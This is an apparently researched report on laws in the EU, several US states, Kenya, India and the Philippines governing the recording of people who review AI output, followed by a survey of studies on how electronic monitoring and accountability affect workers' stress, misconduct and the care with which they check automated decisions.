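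For people who supervise AI, the right to object might be the most important part. A reviewer could refuse, without giving a reason, to let a company train a model on their recordings, and the company couldn't override the refusal by claiming compelling grounds. But each reviewer would have to object individually, and one who fears losing the next contract may not dare to. The change to Article 9 would weaken the argument that a single medical email in a collection of screenshots makes the whole collection unlawful.

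The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person. An AI developer that received coded recordings from an annotation company, without the key to the codes, might then argue that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS objected strongly in February 2026. Their concern is especially relevant to telemetry, because working patterns and typing rhythms can identify people whose names have been removed.

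A separate initiative, the Quality Jobs Act, would add protections for employees. Its aims include more transparent automated decisions and protection from "excessive monitoring", according to *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026). In August, Angene (2026) noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission had not yet decided whether to propose one directive or several. The Commission consulted unions and employers' organisations until 28 September. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December.

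Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to cover ordinary employees as well as platform workers. They argue that a monitoring system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, since privacy rules weren't designed to govern working conditions. They cite an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized EU companies in which 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, has warned that too much regulation could harm competitiveness.

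In a December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for a law that would extend most of the platform directive's bans to every worker in the EU. The law would also prohibit employers from collecting or processing data about workers' "cognitive activity", which the platform directive doesn't mention. Read literally, the second proposal could outlaw using a reviewer's pauses to estimate how sure they were, whether for training or for audits. The resolution doesn't define "cognitive activity". A broad definition would stop employers in Europe from using much of the research on response times, and might also cover alerts that tell tired reviewers to take a break.

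The Commission doesn't have to adopt Parliament's wording. Anything it proposes will need the agreement of Parliament and the member states' governments, and if the proposal is a directive, each country will then have to pass its own law. Governments had two years to do this for platform workers, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline.

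## What the law allows in the United States and where annotators live

Employers in the United States can usually record what people do on a work computer, and they rarely have to ask first. The country has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) that people using a work-issued machine "should expect that there's some type of monitoring". A few states add protections, mostly by requiring employers to tell workers they are being monitored. Kenya, India and the Philippines, where many annotators live, have data protection laws closer to Europe's, but their regulators have little power over a software company in San Francisco.

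### Two exceptions to the wiretap law

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which forbids people to intercept the contents of others' calls, emails and messages. It hardly restricts recording the two-second approval, because waiting time and scroll depth aren't messages to anyone. Keystroke logs and screenshots do capture messages, but two exceptions usually protect the employer.

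One exception is consent. According to FindLaw, an employer doesn't break the law by intercepting a communication if one party to it, such as the employee, agreed beforehand. The box the reviewer ticked on the first day would probably be enough in the United States, though it would count for little in Europe. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, points out that this exception isn't limited to business messages, so an employer with consent can arguably read personal ones too.

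The other exception covers monitoring in the ordinary course of business. DBL's *Workplace Monitoring Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that courts have let employers monitor email, chat and internet use on company systems for reasons such as security, compliance and productivity. The exception can be broad. *Miscellaneous Privacy Protections*, a chapter on privacy law, cites a 2000 decision in which a federal appeals court accepted an alarm company's recording of all its calls, 24 hours a day. But an employer listening to an ordinary call is supposed to stop once it turns out to be personal. A program that takes a screenshot every few minutes can't do that reliably, so a company that records screens is safer relying on consent.

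It is less clear whether "ordinary business" includes training a model. DBL says the exception doesn't cover purposes unrelated to the employer's business. An AI developer could reply that training models is its business, but a hospital that sold recordings of its staff to an AI developer would have a weaker argument.

### States that require notice

New York requires private employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing and get an acknowledgement. The New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022) requires the notice to say that monitoring may happen "at any and all times and by any lawful means". This wording gives the reviewer less information than the phrase "quality and security purposes" did. An employee who refuses to acknowledge the notice has no right to keep the job without being monitored.

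Under the Delaware Code, an employer can either give a single notice that the employee acknowledges or display an electronic notice each day the employee uses the company's email or internet access.

Connecticut has had a notice law since 1998 and strengthened it from 1 October 2026. Employers must now name the places on their premises where monitoring may occur and post notices there. But Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) notes that the state left its definition of electronic monitoring unchanged. That definition covers only information collected "on an employer's premises", so the law may not protect annotators who work from home.

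The maximum penalty in New York and Connecticut is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) records that the responsible agency had collected no related penalties in the last few years. It seems more likely that few workers complained and nobody checked than that every employer complied.

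Maine's new law does more for people who work at home. According to Mondaq's *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, Governor Janet Mills let it become law without her signature, and it appears to cover contract workers. It has been in force since 29 July 2026. Cardman (2026), in *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law*, reports that it requires notice and bars audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home, car or other property unless the job requires it. This should stop an employer from filming an annotator's face just to check that they are working. An employer that wants gaze data might try to get around the ban by listing camera use as a job requirement.

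### California's privacy act

California's law comes closest to Europe's. According to Littler, an employment law firm, the state's Consumer Privacy Act has applied since 1 January 2023 to information about employees, job applicants and independent contractors who live in the state. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $26.6 million and those that handle large volumes of personal data.

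The act requires a company to give notice of what it collects and why, but not to get consent before it starts recording. It also gives people rights to see, correct and, with many exceptions, delete their data. Its regulations also restrict reuse. Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and its purpose must match, or be compatible with, what the person would reasonably expect. Otherwise the company needs consent. If a company logged a reviewer's waiting times for audits and then trained a commercial model on them, the reviewer could make much the same complaint as in Europe. But they couldn't normally sue, because the act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rest.

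New regulations under the act cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as pay, work assignments and dismissal. They protect contractors as well as employees. Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology* says companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give people notice beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

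A company can avoid these duties by putting a person in charge of the decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. A manager who approved a ranking of reviewers in two seconds wouldn't meet this standard, though proving this might require a log of the manager's work.

Companies must also assess the risks of some uses of personal data in advance. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* lists automated tools that infer a worker's reliability or performance from systematic observation among these uses. Scoring reviewers by their scroll depth would probably qualify. Training a model also requires an assessment if the model is meant for purposes such as important decisions about people, emotion recognition or identity checks. Training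 a coding agent on reviewers' pauses doesn't obviously fit any of these, so the rules may be stricter for a company that scores its reviewers than for one that trains an agent to replace them.

California's wiretap law is also stricter than the federal one. It generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to the recording, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. An employee who consents to screen recording can't consent for a friend who is messaging them. But one of the law's main provisions applies only to messages in transit, and a company could argue that it doesn't cover a screenshot of a message already on the screen.

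### What California added in 2026

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work. Two of them could matter to people who supervise AI.

California's AB 1883, which takes effect in January 2027, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data by measuring the nervous system. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), does not limit the ban to biometric data. The law could therefore cover software that infers frustration from the content of a reviewer's comments, which the EU's ban does not. Inferring doubt about a line of code is harder to classify, because doubt is usually a judgement rather than an emotion.

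The bill was originally much broader. The California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the May version, shows that it would also have restricted facial recognition and banned surveillance tools from inferring who was taking part in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Legislators dropped both provisions. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments also removed workers' right to sue, though the final text still mentions employees recovering the penalty of up to $500 per violation. A 2025 bill, AB 1221, would have required employers to explain in writing why each form of surveillance was necessary, according to LegiPlex, but AB 1883 does not.

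From 1 July 2027, SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely on the output of an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing and describe the worker's own data on request. In a legal challenge, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely mainly on the system. That could have helped the Meta employees who sued over their layoffs and couldn't get evidence of how the company had chosen them.

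The law has two weaknesses for a reviewer. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the person corroborating the system's result use the same data that produced it. If a reviewer's score was low because of a two-second approval, the manager could cite the approval time as corroboration. The law also covers "a disciplinary or termination decision" without defining either, so a company that lets a contract expire could say it neither disciplined nor dismissed anyone.

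Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports his concern about its "unfocused notification" requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new version too, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the result a breakthrough because there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring. That is slightly exaggerated, given the privacy act, but it fairly describes most states.

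### Faces in Illinois

The American law that companies fear most when they record faces is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company captures a fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or scan of face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately. In 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, which greatly reduced what companies could owe.

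Under Illinois law, using a webcam program that maps a reviewer's face to estimate where they are looking would be legally risky without a release. The law doesn't list typing rhythm, so a company can probably record that without one. The release gives workers little freedom, because in employment the law defines it as a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". Employers must tell workers about face scans, but they can refuse to hire anyone who doesn't agree to them.

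### Objecting together

Federal labour law protects the ability to object. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, most private-sector employees can act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This covers actions such as the petition against Meta's tracking tool. Employers may not spy on union organising or make people believe they are.

The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who can hire, discipline or direct other employees. Someone who oversees only AI agents doesn't lose protection for that reason.

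Screen recording is hard to reconcile with the rule against spying because a tool that captures every message will capture organisers' messages too. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating monitoring as presumptively illegal if, as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. Her temporary successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older ban on spying remains, but an employee will have trouble relying on it if the employer records everyone for an unrelated reason.

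### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requesting a proposal that Congress could pass. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. By the end of September 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law, and Newsom told reporters that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership".

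These efforts threaten some protections more than others. New York's notice law applies whether or not the monitoring software uses AI, so a ban on AI laws probably wouldn't affect it. AB 1883 applies only to tools that use AI. That narrower scope helped it pass but could also make it easier to override.

### What changes for contractors

Laws about data and communications generally protect anyone, while laws about employment often leave contractors out:

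| Protection | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Federal wiretap law | Yes | Yes |
| New York notice law | Yes | Refers only to employees |
| Connecticut notice law | Yes, on the employer's premises | Only if the company can control how they work |
| Maine surveillance law | Yes | Apparently yes |
| California privacy act | Yes | Yes |
| California's AB 1883 and SB 947 | Yes, from 2027 | Only if state law treats them as an employee |
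| Illinois biometric law | Yes | Yes |
| National Labor Relations Act | Yes | No |

In California a worker normally counts as an employee, whatever the contract calls them, unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. A software company would struggle to show that checking code is outside its usual business. But CalChamber's *Independent Contractor* describes an exemption for genuine dealings between businesses, which can include a sole proprietor. A reviewer who has several clients and sets their own rates might qualify, and a court would then apply an older test.

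AB 1883's definition of an employer includes companies that get workers through a labour contractor, so an AI developer couldn't avoid the ban on reading emotions by leaving the recording to the contractor.

Federal labour law protects contractors least. If ten freelance annotators together refuse a webcam, the client can drop them all without breaking the National Labor Relations Act. Freelancers who jointly demand better terms may also face antitrust claims, because the law can treat them as competing businesses.

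### The same log entry in California and Texas

Suppose the contract reviewer who approved a code change in two seconds lives in California, and the company is large enough for the privacy act to apply. The company may record the decision, the waiting time and the scroll depth if it has told the reviewer what it collects and why. The reviewer can demand a copy of these records. Auditing approvals is an expected use of them, but training a model is one only if the company disclosed it at the start. Even then, the reviewer could dispute whether recording scroll depth is proportionate. A manager may read the log before deciding whether to renew the reviewer's contract. If software in effect makes that decision, the reviewer gets the notice and other rights that companies must provide from January 2027.

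A reviewer who lives in Texas has almost none of these protections. The state's consumer privacy act excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, and its wiretap law requires the consent of only one party. No general law requires the employer to give notice of monitoring. The company could use the log for audits, training and contract renewal, subject mainly to the contract and to laws against discrimination.

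Texas requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, and its attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. But a law in force since January 2026 exempts biometric data used to develop AI models, unless the system is meant to identify particular people. A company that filmed reviewers' eyes to train a coding agent could try to use this exemption.

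A reviewer's right to a copy of their log depends more on where they live than on where the company is based. A Californian company with one reviewer in Oakland and another in Austin could give the Oakland reviewer a copy and lawfully refuse the one in Austin.

### A reviewer in Nairobi

A reviewer in Kenya has far more rights on paper than one in Texas. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 borrows heavily from the GDPR, including its legal bases and its conditions for consent, so a ticked consent box would be a poor legal basis for recording how far the reviewer scrolls. The act covers foreign companies that handle the data of people in Kenya, and it protects contractors as well as employees. The company could claim a legitimate interest in logging approvals, much as it could in Lisbon, but would find it harder to justify using the reviewer's pauses to train a model.

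These rights can be hard to enforce. The maximum administrative fine is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so for a large AI company the maximum is 5 million shillings. In September 2023 the regulator fined a school 4.55 million shillings for publishing pupils' pictures without their parents' consent, and a restaurant 1.85 million for posting a customer's photo. Both were local businesses, and an American company with no office or assets in Kenya could ignore a fine more easily.

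In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country. The court objected that Worldcoin had not done a proper impact assessment and had obtained consent by offering tokens. Later that year the Philippine regulator ordered the same project to stop, partly because payment undermined consent. These rulings concerned permanent bodily identifiers, so they don't rule out paying for recordings of mouse movements. But a company that offers low-income annotators a bonus to switch on a webcam should expect regulators to ask whether the annotators could realistically refuse.

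### India and the Philippines

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties. Until May 2027, annotators there rely mostly on older rules that cover sensitive data, such as passwords, health records and biometrics.

The new act will do little for employees who object to recording. It lets employers use personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment", or to protect themselves from loss or liability. Quality checks on an annotator's work would fit this exception easily, but training a product for a foreign client fits less well. Because the exception refers to employment, a company would normally need a freelance annotator's consent, so freelancers may be better protected than employees. That reverses the American pattern, though freelancers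 depend on the work and will usually agree.

The Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 requires companies to be open about what they collect, to have a legitimate purpose, and to collect no more than that purpose needs. During the pandemic, the National Privacy Commission advised that tracking home workers' mouse movements and keystrokes, or photographing them and their screens, may be excessive. Appen kept using the monitoring software Time Doctor at its Philippine site until a Fairwork assessment, which suggests that outside researchers can sometimes change a company's practices when a regulator's advice has not.

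In both countries, exemptions for outsourcing cover data about foreigners that a client sends for processing, but not data that an outsourcing company collects about its own workers.

### Five moderators ask for their files

Five African content moderators tried to use European law instead. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how they requested their personal data from two outsourcing companies. Three had worked in Kenya for Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris. Two had worked for Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in the Netherlands. The study lists these two under Nigeria, but they had probably moved to Kenya for the job, because their confidentiality agreements were with Sama's Kenyan company, they were paid in Kenyan shillings, and their files contained work permits.

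The moderators were co-researchers, with help from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data rights group, and the African Content Moderators Union. They relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of their data, and Article 20, which lets them receive some of it in a reusable format. A company must normally answer within a month, but can take two more months for complex requests. Tighanimine and colleagues argued that the GDPR applies to any organisation whose personal data flows into or out of the EU, wherever the people the data describes live.

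Each moderator first listed the data they knew the company had collected during their work. They then asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, and later sent a detailed request. Both companies initially refused, saying that Kenyan law applied. The moderators pointed to the companies' European operations and sent up to three follow-ups. The exchanges ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Only one moderator, at Sama, got more information from the follow-ups.

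Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance required an online form that didn't let people request access and portability together, and it sent its responses from a no-reply address. At one point it sent a new procedure with a broken link. Tighanimine and colleagues doubt that people without legal support would have persisted.

| | Teleperformance (three people) | Sama (two people) |
|---|---|---|
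| **First response** | A general data retention policy to one person; later, a link to payslips for all three | Four folders covering personal details, employment, contracts and background checks |
| **Contracts** | One contract, one appointment letter, and neither for the third person | Contracts for both |
| **Confidentiality agreements** | None returned | Both, though one at first lacked a page with eight of its 17 clauses |
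| **Missing** | Payslips in practice, because two people had lost their logins and the third couldn't download them | For one person, a performance rating and payslips for the full period |

Teleperformance told one moderator that some data no longer existed because it deletes certain records after a former employee's account has been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. These include performance reviews, attendance, camera footage, and records of browsing and system use. Deleting them is good for privacy, but it also means that workers who want to know how the company watched them need to ask early, ideally while they are still employed, which is when asking is riskiest.

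### What the contracts said

Teleperformance's documents described content moderators as customer service representatives. One worker was told at hiring that the work would be translation. Another's contract referred to an attached job description that the company didn't supply, and allowed managers to change the duties. Sama's main contracts didn't describe the tasks at all. A separate document for one worker used customer service language to describe dealing with "potentially abusive content", and didn't mention traumatic material.

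Teleperformance's contracts set working weeks of 45 to 48 hours and allowed the company to require more. One contract lasted three months and another a year, with a six-month trial period. A Sama worker had two one-year renewals, then one for a week and one for three months. Teleperformance paid 30,000 to 36,000 shillings a month (roughly $230 to $280), and Sama paid 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance. Bonuses at both companies could add as much as 20% to monthly pay if workers met targets, which the contracts didn't specify. The moderators recalled constant performance monitoring and said they had never seen their scores. One Sama worker received a rating of 0 and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings in an annual review.

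Sama called its confidentiality agreements mutual. They covered information about employees and almost any part of the company's operations, which could include working hours and performance standards. They lasted for five years after the job ended and allowed the company to seek money and to ask a court to silence a worker. Neither worker had received a copy when hired, so both had been bound by limits on discussing their monitoring without having the text to check.

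### Does the GDPR reach Nairobi?

Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It covers five people at two companies, too few to show how common these practices are. The five were also unusual because they had all left their jobs, spoken publicly and had expert help. The published analysis concentrates on contracts and doesn't cover the records that might reveal surveillance. An incomplete file isn't always illegal, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the right to a copy extends to whole documents only when people need them to exercise their data rights effectively.

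The bigger difficulty is that moving data into or out of Europe doesn't by itself make the GDPR apply. Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to data handling in the context of the activities of a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the handling takes place. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Other articles restrict sending data abroad, but they bind organisations that the GDPR already covers.

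The moderators may still have been right about Teleperformance. Article 3 of the GDPR doesn't require the person to live in Europe, so the regulation could well apply to Kenyan staff records if the Paris headquarters helps decide how the group handles them. A global retention policy is some evidence of central control. The argument is weaker for Sama, because someone would have to connect records held by a Kenyan company with the activities of a Dutch office. No court or regulator ruled on the requests. Both companies eventually sent documents, but they may have found it easier to comply in part than to argue.

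The companies said Kenyan law applied, and the moderators could also have requested their data under that law. Kenya's act gives people a right of access too, and its regulations give a company seven days to answer instead of a month.

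## How being recorded changes the way people review

A reviewer who approved a code change in two seconds might read the next one more carefully after learning that the company logs how long reviewers take and how far they scroll. They might instead scroll to the bottom, wait ten seconds and approve it unread, or stop raising doubts that make them look slow. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in call centres, offices and laboratories, and have found some evidence of both better and worse work.

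### Small effects on average

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, appeared in 2022. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples of people. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when they move together perfectly:

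| Outcome | Samples | People (approx.) | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Chance that a monitored person scores higher than an unmonitored one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,500 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49% |
| Stress | 34 | 8,200 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 56% |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,300 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 44% |
| Misconduct | 11 | 2,800 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 55% |

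The last column converts the correlations into percentages, which are easier to picture, assuming two groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve. If monitoring made no difference, every figure would be 50%. The effects on stress, satisfaction and misconduct are real but small, and the effect on performance is indistinguishable from zero, whether the studies measured the quantity of work or its quality.

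The other meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, it also found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. An early version (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*) had 73 samples and reported a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance of the main task, which the larger analysis did not confirm.

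Monitoring can matter in particular settings even if its average correlation with performance is zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies from study to study, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it follows a bell curve, monitoring goes with better performance in a little under half of settings and worse performance in the rest. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, suggests that opposing effects may also cancel out. For example, a reviewer could try harder because their work is logged, but also resent the logging enough to lose interest in the job.

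How the employer uses the data seems to matter more than whether it collects any. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it didn't, or about 65% and 49% on the measure in the last column. Job satisfaction was also much lower with feedback, and lower where people had performance targets. An annotator who works against a timer and sees a running score is in roughly this position, unlike a reviewer whose approvals go into an archive that nobody opens.

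The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratories, perhaps because participants in a half-hour experiment don't risk losing their jobs. But most of the field studies compared people who were already in different jobs, or asked workers how much monitoring they experienced. Employers may monitor stressful jobs more heavily, so monitoring may not have caused all of the extra stress. Misconduct may also lead to monitoring, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras. Half of the studies also date from 2009 or earlier.

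Newer surveys also link monitoring with stress. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers in which those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed 365 blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations and found more stress where there was more monitoring. Contrary to their expectations, they found no sign that the link was weaker where workers had an influential works council, a supervisor who consulted them, or monitoring meant to help them develop.

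That is awkward for people who would accept recording under negotiated protections, but it isn't decisive. The workers rated their council's general influence, and a specific agreement to keep records away from managers might do more. *Article published* (2025), an announcement from the German university FAU, summarises an experiment by Mauren Wolff and Cornelia Niessen that gives this some support. They asked 886 people to react to descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers could see the data, people expected more anxiety about being judged, felt a greater invasion of privacy and were less willing to accept the system. These were reactions to imagined workplaces, but they suggest that a rule about who can open the log could matter to reviewers as much as what it contains.

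### A curtain in a phone factory

Watching people can make their work worse if it leads them to hide better methods. *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School, describes a mobile phone factory in southern China where the assembly lines stood in the open so that managers could see everyone. Students who took jobs on the lines discovered that workers had invented faster ways to put phones together but went back to the official method whenever a manager came near, because hiding an improvement was easier than explaining it.

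Bernstein then had curtains hung around four of the factory's 32 lines, chosen at random. Over the following months, output of defect-free phones on those lines rose by 10–15%.

The curtain stopped managers from watching how the workers did their jobs, but the workers could still see each other, and the factory still counted the phones they made and the defects. Planting errors and counting how many a reviewer catches similarly measures the result without monitoring the method. Recording scroll depth does monitor the method, so a reviewer who checks a change by running tests in another window may start scrolling through it as well, just so that the log shows it, and have less time for the tests.

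The comparison is limited because factory workers improve one task together over thousands of repetitions, while a code reviewer often works alone on changes that differ from each other. The experiment was also small, with four production lines. But Bernstein's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people work best when managers can see everything they do.

Monitoring may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored at work were more likely to say that they took unapproved breaks, ignored instructions or worked slowly on purpose. The researchers also gave 200 other people a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who were told that they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest.

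Thiel and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour when monitored. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for it. The effect was weaker when the researchers treated participants respectfully and paid them the reward they had promised.

An organisation assigns a human reviewer to an AI system so that somebody takes responsibility for the decision. If the reviewer thinks an audit team will catch anything serious, the log could weaken the check it was meant to strengthen. However, cheating on a task in a study is very different from skimming a code change, and a professional reviewer may take more pride in the work than a participant in a one-off experiment.

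Improving one measured behaviour can also make an unmeasured one worse. Scientific American reports a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers broke the daily limit on driving hours less often but crashed more. They may have been hurrying to finish before their hours ran out. A company that gives reviewers a maximum time for each approval should expect something similar.

### Where monitoring went with better work

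Some studies link monitoring to better performance. *The Invisible Eye?*, a paper on call centres, reports that workers scored higher on call quality when less time passed between assessments. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice. Monitoring was associated with better performance whether its aim was to develop staff or to prevent misbehaviour, partly because monitored employees were more confident in their abilities. A survey like this can't rule out that better-run firms both monitor more and have better staff.

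Scientific American mentions two more successes of monitoring. An Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, the productivity of the best remote workers fell by nearly 20% after they got permission to switch off their monitoring software.

That drop is good evidence that the software had been affecting productivity. But it happened only when nobody explained the permission. When top performers heard that they had earned the freedom through their work, their productivity didn't fall. A company that stops logging its reviewers might want to tell them why, in case they conclude that nobody cares about the reviews any more.

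The purpose an employer gives for monitoring may matter too. In the early version of their meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance when the stated aim was safety or record-keeping, and −0.05 when employers gave no reason. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so the difference is only suggestive. Their final version gives firmer support for openness, since workers who understood the monitoring and how their employer would use the data thought it fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs.

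### Answering for accuracy

The best evidence for checking up on reviewers comes from experiments on accountability, the expectation that you will have to justify what you did. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known one in 2000. Students in a simulated cockpit used an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes it failed to report a problem or gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and a student who relied on it would miss the problem or follow the advice.

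Students who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer of these errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier report by the same researchers, found the same pattern in two different groups. These experiments are closer to AI review than anything in the monitoring research, because they measured whether people caught a machine's mistakes.

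*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment, in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battlefield search. Students made more mistakes with an automated aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless they were accountable for their choices. Presumably the accountable students checked the worse aid more carefully.

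Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Still, the results suggest that an experienced reviewer who already feels responsible has little to gain from an audit.

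These findings can be reconciled with the work of Thiel and colleagues. Monitoring gives others a record of what a person did, while accountability gives the person a reason to be ready to explain it. If no one discusses a keystroke log with the reviewer, the reviewer is monitored but not held accountable. That could make the reviewer feel less responsible, in which case there is no reason to expect the benefits that Skitka and her colleagues found.

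Accountability does not always work. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* covers 3,266 managers at one company who rated 17,149 employees. Making the managers accountable did not noticeably narrow the gap between the ratings of white and minority staff. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands although they knew somebody was evaluating them. People who thought nobody was watching might have done even worse, but the experiment had no such group for comparison.

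### Explaining how, to whom

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it does the most to make people think harder when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person wants accuracy, knows the subject reasonably well, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how the decision was made than how it turned out.

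People behave differently when these conditions change. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking. If they have already committed to a view when they learn that they must explain it, they look for reasons why it was right. Bernstein's factory workers knew that their managers wanted to see the official method, so they showed it to them.

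Applied to people who review AI output, these findings suggest the following:

| What the company does | What the reviewer answers for | Does the reviewer know what the audience wants? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks reviewers by speed | Output | Yes, fast approvals | Less reading |
| Scores annotators on matching the expected label | Outcome | Yes, the usual answer | Conformity |
| Disciplines whoever approved a change that later failed | Outcome | Yes, no failures | Too many refusals |
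| Records reviewers secretly and confronts them later | Whatever the log shows | Not until afterwards | Excuses |
| Asks reviewers to explain a random sample of decisions, good and bad | Process | No | More careful reading |

These are predictions rather than findings about AI reviewers. In most of the studies that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, students worked on a judgement problem for about an hour. Wilkins points out in an Arizona State University thesis that accountability research has mostly studied people working with other people, and much less often people working with automation.

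Holding people accountable for their process means asking for their reasons, so it doesn't justify recording scrolling and pauses, even though these are part of the process. A reviewer can explain that they skipped most of a change because a machine had generated it, and an auditor can judge whether that was sensible. Without the explanation, scroll depth is just a number for the reviewer to raise. Once reviewers know that the auditors like to see 90% of each change on screen, they can satisfy them without thinking.

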